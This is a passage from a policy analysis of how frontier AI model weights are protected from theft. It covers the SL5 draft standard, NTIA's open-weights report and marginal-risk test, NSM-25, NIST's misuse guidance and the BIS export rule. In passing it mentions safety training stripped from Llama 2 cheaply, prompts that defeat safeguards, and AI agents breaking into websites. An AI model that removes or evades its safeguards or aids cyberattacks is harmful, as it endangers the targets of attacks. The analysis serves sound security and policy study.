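RAND described SL5 only in outline. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out how to achieve it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present a preliminary draft, written as a supplement to a US government catalogue of security controls. They thank senior security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, among others, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document. Like RAND's report, the standard has no official force.

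The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, a company keeps its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if an attack goes unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues point out that this limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. They suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its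 answer. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

The draft's main reason for such strong protection is the case of a company close to fully automating AI research, rather than the use of models in cyberattacks. Such a company's models would be worth more for internal research than for sale. Thiergart and colleagues expect rival states to want those models, or to want to keep them from others, because of their economic and geopolitical importance. Each company decides which capabilities make a model sensitive enough for SL5, and these could but need not include offensive cyber capability. The isolated network would not suit a model that the public uses over the internet, even if that model was very good at hacking.

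Some of the necessary technology does not yet exist. The protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not design such protections to withstand physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents. To do so, the company may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes special hardware to guard weights, partly for national security settings where the protected areas of existing chips are not enough. The same hardware might help countries verify one another's promises about how they use models.

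### Protecting the techniques as well

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They kept RAND's five classes of attacker, identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels. These levels add to RAND's levels for weights, since anyone who gets the weights can learn something about the techniques behind them. But a company may set different targets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

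These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computation required for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They treat insights mainly as a commercial and strategic asset but say some could make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

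Limits on outgoing data do little to protect important ideas, because an employee can reveal them in conversation. The experts consulted for the new study rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, whereas the 2024 study gave bribery the lowest score for OC1 and OC2, the two least capable classes of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing knowledge among staff so that few people know all of it. At the top two security levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and it might need government support.

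### The level that companies have reached

In a talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the SL5 draft, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, and that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4. This was her personal estimate, and she stressed that the companies do not publish this information. In 2026, the Financial Times reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, which is roughly consistent with her estimate. Nevo, in a proposal that cites sources from 2025, judged that the United States was still years away from being able to protect its AI systems from hostile states.

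These estimates are not audits, and Thiergart and Nevo both argue for stronger security. Giving a company a single security level can also mislead, because each level requires meeting every requirement of the levels below it. A company that has installed SL4 hardware but neglected an SL2 control has not reached SL2 by RAND's definition. Still, the estimates agree on the main point, and Anthropic's own risk report supports them.

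Nevo gives two reasons why companies might not close the gap themselves. They would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind competitors that did not. He notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures for models with comparable dangers. His examples concern biological and chemical attacks rather than hacking.

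Nevo wants the government to develop the means of reaching SL5 now, even if nobody uses them immediately. Under his proposal, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. The government would also build and own highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo justifies the expense by pointing to the growing dependence of the economy, the armed forces and cyber defence on AI. He is as concerned about an enemy sabotaging these systems as about theft.

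### Objections to the levels

Some security specialists doubt that any system can keep out a determined state. Some of RAND's own experts thought that no defence would be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation, while others believed that the SL3 measures were enough against everyone. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. Even imperfect defences could force an attacker to spend more money and take greater risks. Much of the evidence that might settle the dispute is secret, so outsiders should treat the top two levels as informed proposals.

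Insiders and criminal gangs may also not belong in the same class, because stopping an employee with legitimate access requires different measures from stopping a gang working from abroad. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, and SL3 includes the measures against both. As a result, a company worried mainly about one has to pay for protection against the other before it can claim SL3.

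Fixed security levels could turn security into a checklist, and a company can carry out every measure on a list and still leave a gap that an attacker can use. RAND recognised this danger and said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It wanted them to inform security teams' decisions, and from SL2 upwards it included tests in which outsiders attack the system. RAND also had good reason to be specific, because without shared definitions each company can decide for itself what counts as secure. But its disclaimer helps less once a law or code refers to one of the levels, because companies then have an incentive to satisfy the list even where a different measure would protect the weights better.

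## The July 2024 US report on openly released weights

RAND wrote its security levels for developers who want to keep their weights private. Other developers publish theirs, and Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of publishing weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, prepared the report. It requested comments through the Federal Register in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. On 30 July 2024, NTIA published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

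None of NTIA's recommendations concerns protecting closed weights from theft. The report's evidence is still relevant to theft, because a stolen model, like a published one, gives an attacker a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw. If a published model would not help an attacker much, a stolen model of the same ability wouldn't either.

### Cyber risks and benefits

NTIA examined two threats to public safety, which were help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. In both cases, it worried that anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards and adapt the model. Researchers had removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing its performance. An attacker could also fine-tune a model (train it further) on hacking tasks. NTIA thought this would most help those who attack often enough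 to have plenty of training data and somewhere to experiment. That description fits intelligence agencies and established criminal groups better than amateurs.

The first misuse the report named was deception, such as phishing emails and cloned voices. Attackers might also use open models to find and exploit software flaws automatically, or to write viruses, ransomware and other malware. The resulting volume of attacks could overwhelm law enforcement. Attackers could also use open models to attack other AI systems, for example by poisoning their training data. An endnote adds that attackers might steal the weights of closed models by generating prompts that defeat the safeguards, but the research it cites is about extracting training data.

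The evidence for these claims was thin. NTIA cited one incident, in which criminals used Llama 2 to help design a tool for downloading employees' login details. It wrote in the main text that the model "may have helped", but in an endnote that it did. The most striking experiments, in which AI agents broke into websites without human feedback, used closed models. NTIA also cited a January 2024 assessment in which the British government expected that finding and exploiting flaws would continue to rely on human experts in the near term. Any extra help would therefore go mainly to attackers who were already capable.

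NTIA weighed these risks against several benefits to defenders. A company can run an open model on its own machines, so it can analyse sensitive data without sending it to an AI provider. It can also adapt the model to its own network and shrink it to save money. NTIA's example was SecurityBERT, a threat-detection model, although it is far too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. Models that help attackers find flaws can also help defenders find and repair them. Security testers who imitate foreign hackers also need access to the kinds of model those hackers use. However, NTIA noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

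NTIA did not conclude whether attackers or defenders gained more. It wrote that the added cyber risk from open weights "remains unclear" and probably varied with the type of attack and the skill of the attacker. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue the trend, and hackers might not change methods that already worked. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other deception. That is a weak reason to protect a frontier model's weights, because less capable models can also write convincing emails.

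The report's geopolitical chapter also raises a concern about open release that does not depend on models' hacking ability. Rival countries could build on American models without paying to train their own, which would undercut US controls on chip exports and could erode the American lead.

### The test of marginal risk

NTIA counted only marginal risks and benefits. To qualify, a risk had to meet three conditions:

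1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those that developers have already published.

The third condition matters only for policies that would restrict publication, since a restriction can't recall what people have already downloaded.

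Automated discovery of software flaws illustrates the test. The first condition concerns what an attacker gains by having the weights instead of an account. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because the model ran on its own service. Hackers using downloaded weights would not have faced that obstacle. But NTIA pointed out that these hackers had used a closed model even though open ones were available, so the advantage of open weights can't have been decisive for them.

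The second condition requires a comparison with existing tools. Attackers could already download Metasploit, a free collection of exploits and testing tools, and NTIA cited no evidence that open models found flaws that such tools missed. Better evidence came in 2026 from a closed model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. According to R Street's *Model Panic*, it found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and the video software FFmpeg. Existing tools had missed the decades-old flaws, so publishing a model with this ability would meet the second condition.

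Whether it met the third would depend on the date. In July 2026, publishing the weights of Mythos would have added a great deal to what attackers could already download, while publishing another model as capable as GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released the month before, would have added little. The marginal risk of releasing Mythos largely disappears once someone publishes an equally capable model.

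NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. It also acknowledged a serious difficulty with its own test, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might emerge only after the dangerous weights had been released.

### The recommendation and its indicators

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose the second, concluding that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included requiring a licence before release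 and allowing public access only to models hosted by their developers.

For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. The most useful indicators would give early warning. Closed models were usually ahead of open ones, so testing them would show what open models might soon be able to do. NTIA recommended audits of leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models needed testing before their developers published the weights.

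The report used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and the same ability appearing in an open one. Restrictions work best during that period. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said no general estimate was possible. Stability AI, which publishes models itself, calculated that open developers had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but about eight months to rival GPT-3.5.

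The four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber capability in July 2026 leave very little time to make a rule. After Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule. NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

NTIA also doubted that a model's size was a good guide to its danger. Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, fell outside the order's definition but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA therefore listed ten factors for officials to consider, including training data, computing power, number of users and measured performance on particular tasks. Of the ten, measured performance would connect a restriction most directly to a model's hacking ability.

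An appendix gives a weapons example with two indicators: how much expertise a person would need to make a weapon with the model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. In the example, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a supplier with no legal restrictions. NTIA offered no equivalent for cyberattacks, where the choice would be harder because an attacker needs no regulated materials. The government would have to control access to the model or get vulnerable systems repaired before the attacker reached them.

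### What guarding a closed model still protects

One objection to protecting weights on cyber grounds follows from the marginal risk test. If attackers can download a model with similar abilities for free, securing a closed model denies them only whatever extra ability it has. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

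Supporters of this view can point to events in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their cyber safeguards. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes as the market's reply. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the controls' difficulty to the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere.

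GLM-5.2 was not comparable, however. AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short cyber tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated attacks against whole networks. Both Claude models predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had seen. The government also lifted its order only after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and that agreement may explain the reversal just as well.

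The main reply to the objection is that the abilities open models still lack are the most dangerous ones. Closed models can also improve a little or a lot in the few months it takes open models to catch up. The more they improve, the more a thief gains by stealing the latest one instead of downloading an open model. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the advances of April 2026. The Kimi K3 tests suggest that open models still could not do the hardest exploit work that summer.

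The gap between release dates may also understate what a thief could gain, since the thief might steal a model before its developer releases it. If the thief then published the weights, other attackers would have them too, and defenders would lose the months they had expected for repairs.

The difference in price supports the objection, because many attackers don't need the best model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts don't help if the model lacks a required ability altogether, but they may be enough against poorly defended targets.

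The reply is therefore persuasive for the newest models, but less so as they age. By July 2026, stolen Opus 4.6 weights would have given a thief little more than GLM-5.2 did on short tasks, though they might still have helped with longer attacks. A security rule based on cyber capability should be strictest for models well ahead of the open ones, and could be relaxed as open models catch up.

### Open models and the 2026 federal review

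In 2024, NTIA could say that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built abroad. By September 2026, most of the capable open models were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A US restriction on publishing weights would therefore affect fewer of the models that attackers might choose. NTIA had already noted that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not impose similar restrictions.

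President Donald Trump's administration initially exempted open models from its voluntary federal review of advanced AI, which followed a June 2026 executive order. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the review covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber and attack abilities, but that open models might have to undergo it later if their abilities advanced sharply.

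The White House seems to have reconsidered quickly. On 13 August, Ifeng's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026) relayed a Wired report that officials expected to include open models in the review within months, once those models matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials feared that customers would distrust open models without government approval, which could discourage American companies from making them. They also recognised that a test lasting up to 30 days could slow development. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the review's rules.

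If the review is meant to prevent cyberattacks, it makes sense to leave out open models that are well behind the frontier, because they add little marginal risk. A permanent exemption would not make sense, because testing an open model is useful mainly before its weights are public, whereas a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release. This is why NTIA wanted criteria for testing open models in advance. The plan that Wired reported is closer to NTIA's advice, but it depends on someone measuring an open model's abilities before the developer publishes it.

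Once the weights are public, the government has fewer options. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are a poor chokepoint, partly because people can pass copies to one another without going through any company. The French company Mistral, for example, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to have no central point of control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also notes that a US rule of January 2025 on exporting closed weights excluded published ones.

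Hardware is a better candidate, since large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. An article in Just Security acknowledges that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause costly delays, but expresses doubt that export controls can succeed where open releases have spread the technology around the world. The government can also target the companies that make the models. In July 2026, Uren, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the government seemed certain to add some Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The reason he gave was commercial: to protect investment in American frontier models. He also reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions, including on open-weight models. Since most of the capable open models are Chinese, such restrictions could do more to preserve the gap than an American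 rule about American weights.

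## The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, three months after NTIA's report on weights that developers publish, President Biden addressed the theft of AI technology in a memorandum to federal agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered NSM-25, carried out an instruction in Executive Order 14110 and includes a classified annex. It stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when President Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

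NSM-25 covers both AI cyber capability and the protection of model weights, but it does not present the first as a reason for the second, although writers often cite it as doing so. One sentence at the start of section 3 lists the two subjects side by side. Section 3.2, on theft, gives the American lead in AI as the reason for protection. Section 3.3, on misuse, orders tests for cyber capability but does not connect the results to how well developers guard their models, and neither section refers to the other.

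### Protection from foreign intelligence

Section 3.2 begins with a judgement that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI innovations and repurpose them for their own national security goals. It then sets a policy to protect AI intellectual property and infrastructure "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities", and to help companies where necessary.

This passage could cover cyberattacks, since a foreign state's national security goals may include them, but it could also cover weapons design and surveillance. Section 3.2 mentions cyber activity only once, when it lists "advanced cyber espionage" among spying methods that also include research collaborations, investment schemes and insiders. The phrase refers to a way of stealing AI, not a use for stolen AI.

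Biden gave agencies three tasks under this section:

- **Intelligence priorities.** The staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, had 90 days to review what those agencies collect. They had to recommend changes that would help identify foreign threats to the AI industry and to related sectors such as chipmaking.
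- **Supply-chain weak points.** ODNI had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. It and several departments then had to reduce those risks as far as the law allowed.
- **Foreign investment.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign stakes in American businesses, had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to certain proprietary information. The list covers training techniques, algorithmic improvements, hardware advances and "critical technical artifacts", which include weights.

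If a foreign fund offered to buy a stake in an American developer, with the right to inspect its systems, the committee would examine under the third task whether the fund could gain access to the weights. If the developer had no foreign investors, the committee would have nothing to review, however poorly the company protected its servers. None of the three tasks requires developers to do anything, including reach a particular level of security.

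The White House fact sheet released the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), goes further than the memorandum's public text. It calls collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI "a top-tier intelligence priority", whereas the memorandum orders only a review of priorities. It also says agencies must give developers the timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they need to "keep their inventions secure", while the memorandum promises help only "as necessary". The classified annex may contain firmer orders. Even in the fact sheet, though, the duties fall on the government, and the word "inventions" suggests that the concern is property.

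### Critical technical artifacts

Section 3.2 covers model weights under the term "critical technical artifacts" and never uses the word "weights". Section 7 defines these artifacts as information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if someone other than the developer had it. Under current methods, the definition includes the weights of a trained AI system and, in some cases, the associated training data and code.

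The definition depends on a model's cost, not its danger. If one model writes exploits and another forecasts the weather, and each cost $100 million to train, both sets of weights qualify because a thief who copies either file avoids most of that expense. Section 3.2 limits its concern to artifacts that give access to "powerful AI capabilities", but those capabilities need not be useful in an attack.

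An advantage of basing the definition on cost is that it allows for future AI systems whose abilities might depend on something other than weights, which a rule written only for weights would not cover. The definition arguably also covers a large enough collection of a model's outputs, since a rival could use them for distillation.

NSM-25 barely addresses open release. It defines "open-weight model" but otherwise uses the term only in a clause about moving models to government test facilities. It does not restrict publication, and the investment clause covers proprietary information, which would exclude weights that anyone can download. Leaving open weights unrestricted fits a concern with property and national advantage better than a fear of cyberattack, but the White House may have accepted NTIA's finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions.

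### Tests for misuse

Section 3.3 lists offensive cyber capability among the risks of misuse. It assigned most of its work to the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The NSA was responsible for classified cyber tests. The table lists the tasks in NSM-25 most directly related to theft or cyber capability, with dates counted from 24 October 2024.

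| Section | Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2(b)(i) | National Security Council staff and ODNI | Review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI | 90 days (22 January 2025) |
| 3.2(b)(ii) | ODNI, with other agencies | List weak points in the AI supply chain | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| 3.2(d)(i) | Committee on Foreign Investment | Consider foreign access to critical technical artifacts | None |
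| 3.3(e)(i) | US AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| 3.3(e)(ii) | US AI Safety Institute | Issue guidance to developers on testing for and managing risks | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| 3.3(e)(v) | US AI Safety Institute | Report its findings to the president | 270 days (21 July 2025), then yearly |
| 3.3(f)(ii) | NSA's AI Security Center | Develop classified tests of offensive cyber capability | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
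| 4.2(e)(ii)(J) | NSA director, as National Manager for national security systems | Issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in those systems | 150 days (23 March 2025) |

The tests of two frontier models depended on the companies' cooperation. The tests were to measure each model's ability to aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the creation of other models with such abilities. The institute would then give the developer and the national security adviser the results, along with any appropriate mitigations before release.

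The NSA's tests were to assess how much AI systems could accelerate offensive cyber operations "if misused". Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on recommendations for reducing the risk.

A finding about cyber capability could have led to better protection of weights through this channel. For example, the institute might have told a developer that its model was too good at writing exploits to be kept on poorly secured servers. But the White House did not instruct the institute to consider theft when making recommendations, and the developer was free to ignore them. The national security adviser was also well placed to connect cyber capability with the risk of theft, because he would receive the institute's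 test results and the National Security Council staff were helping to review the intelligence on threats to AI companies. However, the public text did not require anyone to compare the test results with that intelligence.

Two other clauses in section 3.3 come close to addressing weight security. One directs the NSA, the FBI, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to publish guidance, where appropriate, on known vulnerabilities in AI systems and ways to avoid them during training and deployment. It does not mention theft. The other directs the Energy Department to arrange for the "rapid and secure transfer" of models, including proprietary ones, to facilities that test for nuclear and radiological risks. This clause requires the government to protect the models it tests, but only in transit, and the tests do not concern cyberattacks.

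Section 4 adds little about protecting frontier model weights because it concerns the government's own use of AI. Section 4.1, on hiring, purchasing and sharing models with allies, calls for purchasing rules that include objective measures of the security of AI bought by defence and intelligence agencies. Since NSM-25 defines "AI security" to include protection from theft, such rules might eventually have affected how suppliers guard their weights, but the memorandum does not call for this. Section 4.2 warns that foreign states may try to extract sensitive information from government AI systems. The cybersecurity guidance it orders would have protected a copy of a model running on a national security system, but not the developer's original.

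### How analysts read the memorandum

*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the protection of AI companies as counterintelligence. It argues on grounds of cost that spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models would make little sense if China could steal them cheaply. As an example of poor security, it cites a 2022 breach at the chipmaker Nvidia, in which criminals took chip designs, source code and the login details of more than 71,000 employees. It discusses the cyber tests separately, under AI safety.

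*Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Lawfare, 2024) goes through the memorandum section by section. It also treats AI cyber capability separately from critical technical artifacts, which it discusses only in connection with foreign interference.

R Street's summary combines the theft provisions of section 3.2 with some of the AI Safety Institute's tasks from section 3.3 under a single heading about foreign interference and cyber threats. R Street includes the institute's guidance, benchmarks and recommendations to developers, but omits both sets of tests for offensive cyber capability. Although it merges the two sections, R Street still gives the national lead as the reason for protection, concluding that these efforts together protect America's "technological edge and leadership".

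The three readings differ more in arrangement than in substance, and none includes the claim that the White House wanted weights protected because of what the models could do in a cyberattack. Support for that interpretation has to come from the classified annex, which covers how to counter adversaries' use of AI, or from guidance that the AI Safety Institute wrote for developers.

### The draft guidance on misuse

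The institute had begun that guidance before Biden signed NSM-25. In July 2024 it published a first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The draft sets seven objectives for developers, the third of which is to "manage the risks of model theft". A developer following it would go through these steps:

1. List the ways in which malicious actors might misuse the planned model, including to automate cyberattacks.
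2. Estimate the model's dangerous capabilities before training it, by comparing it with existing models.
3. Estimate the probability that each kind of actor could steal it.
4. Combine the two estimates, and adjust or halt development if the risk exceeds what the company has decided to tolerate.
5. Increase security in proportion to the danger of misuse and to how much preventing theft would reduce it.

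This supplies the connection missing from NSM-25. How well a developer should protect a model depends partly on how useful the model would be in an attack, regardless of its commercial value.

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, cites section 3.3(e)(ii) of NSM-25, the clause on guidance for developers, as one of its mandates. Theft is not among the five topics that clause lists for the guidance, but measures to prevent malicious use are. The institute therefore arrived at weight security by considering misuse, and did not need the argument about foreign intelligence in section 3.2.

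According to a new appendix on cyber risk, people who want to use a model for hacking may also be able to steal it by hacking. The appendix therefore advises developers to consider whether their security would keep out the attackers they have identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". This advice applies wherever theft would undermine the developer's other precautions, such as offering the model only through a service that it controls.

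The draft is less demanding about chemical and biological risks, for which it says developers may not need the highest levels of security for their weights unless their assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. A lone amateur who wants help making a toxin probably can't break into an AI company, but an established hacking group might. This reason for stronger protection is specific to cyber capability, and NSM-25 doesn't include a similar one.

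The appendix also shows how to estimate the extra harm from a model. Suppose a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time on each operation. The attacker can then carry out 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks, so the added risk is 25% of the existing harm from attacks of that kind. If those attacks already cost the world $4 billion a year, the model would add $1 billion a year.

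A developer could extend this calculation to theft, although the draft does not. If the developer put the chance of theft at 5% a year and assumed that a thief would share the model with every such attacker, the expected extra harm would be $50 million for each year of use. This estimate also assumes that safeguards on the hosted version prevent all misuse and that attackers have no comparable open model. If either assumption is wrong, theft would add less harm. The institute warns that the real effect of automation might be less than proportional, because additional targets may be harder to attack, or more than proportional, because cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

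### A softer second draft

The second draft is softer than the first. The objective on theft became "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". The institute dropped the separate practice of comparing the risk with the company's tolerance before developing a more capable model. It kept the advice to adjust or halt development, but now as a response to learning that the risk of unauthorized access has increased. Under the second draft, security practices should match the risk "to the extent possible", a qualification missing from the corresponding practice in July.

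The second draft also makes the guidance more specific. It suggests requiring two people to approve sensitive access, and says cloud companies can protect the weights they host and work with developers to keep that protection proportionate to the risk of misuse.

The institute received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The SIIA, a software trade association, wanted the institute to label practices as "aspirational" where it could not provide technical guidance. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. NIST says it revised the draft to make it more useful to developers of open models. That could explain the words "if necessary", since published weights don't need guarding. The public record does not show which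 comments led to which changes.

Both drafts also cover developers who choose to publish the weights of dangerous models. The first treats releasing weights as a form of deployment, which should go ahead only when the developer has the misuse risk under control. The second advises developers to modify or delay a deployment if they can't adequately manage its risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute thus applied the same concern to publication and theft, which is necessary if the reason to protect weights is to prevent cyber misuse.

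The guidance was voluntary, and no one would have checked whether developers followed it. Its notes cite RAND's 2024 report, but it recommends none of RAND's security levels. Instead, it refers developers to general cybersecurity standards and lets them decide how much protection is enough. On cyber risk, it recommends only that a company's plans "include consideration" of whether its security is sufficient, so a company could consider the question, accept the risk and still follow the guidance.

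### Which tasks agencies completed

Every deadline in the table fell after 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office and rescinded Executive Order 14110. NSM-25 relied on the order's definitions but remained in force for almost 17 more months.

The institute published its second draft on 15 January 2025, more than three months before the deadline for guidance. It accepted comments until 15 March but apparently never issued a final version. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still called the document a draft.

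The institute also seems to have completed the two model tests. The second draft cites the institute's evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, published in November and December 2024. But NSM-25 may not have prompted these tests. A senior Biden official, quoted by CSIS, said in remarks about the memorandum that the institute had already secured voluntary agreements with companies to test their models before release.

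There is little public evidence about the rest. The NSA's cyber tests were classified, and the intelligence review and the list of supply-chain weak points would not normally become public either. The main departments and ODNI had to report on all their tasks within 270 days, but only to the president. According to Parrish and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the memorandum left national security agencies to police themselves. The group was worried about how agencies use AI, but because of the same secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the provisions on theft made any developer's weights safer.

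## US controls on weights and data centres, January to July 2025

NSM-25 placed no duty on developers. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued two measures that could have: an export rule that made model weights a controlled item, and an executive order on data centres. The Trump administration had abandoned both by the end of July 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the Federal Register on 15 January. BIS issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the agency require a licence before a company sends controlled goods or technology abroad. BIS could attach conditions to its permission, whereas under Executive Order 14110 it could only ask developers for information. Most of the framework concerns advanced chips, but it also included what would have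 been the first export control on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security conditions.

### Which weights the rule covered

BIS added entry 4E091 to the list of items that may need an export licence. It covers the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting and preparing the training data does not. BIS described computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they became available.

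There were three exclusions:

- **Published weights.** Open-weight models needed no licence, whatever their size.
- **Modified open models.** A company could train a published model further and keep the result private. The new weights stayed outside the control if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.
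- **Closed models behind the best open one.** The control did not apply to a model trained with less computation than it would take to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks.

Under the last exclusion, the threshold rose with the performance of the best open model. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert weights less powerful than those they could download. This turned NTIA's test of marginal risk into a rule, but the rule could miss models useful for cyberattacks. Because it compared models on general benchmarks, a closed model with modest overall ability that was unusually good at writing exploits could have escaped the control. So could an open model that a company had privately trained for hacking, within the limit on extra computation.

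The rule also applied to weights produced abroad if the developer trained them on chips subject to US export controls. BIS expected this to cover many foreign developers, since they were using such chips.

### Cyber operations among the reasons

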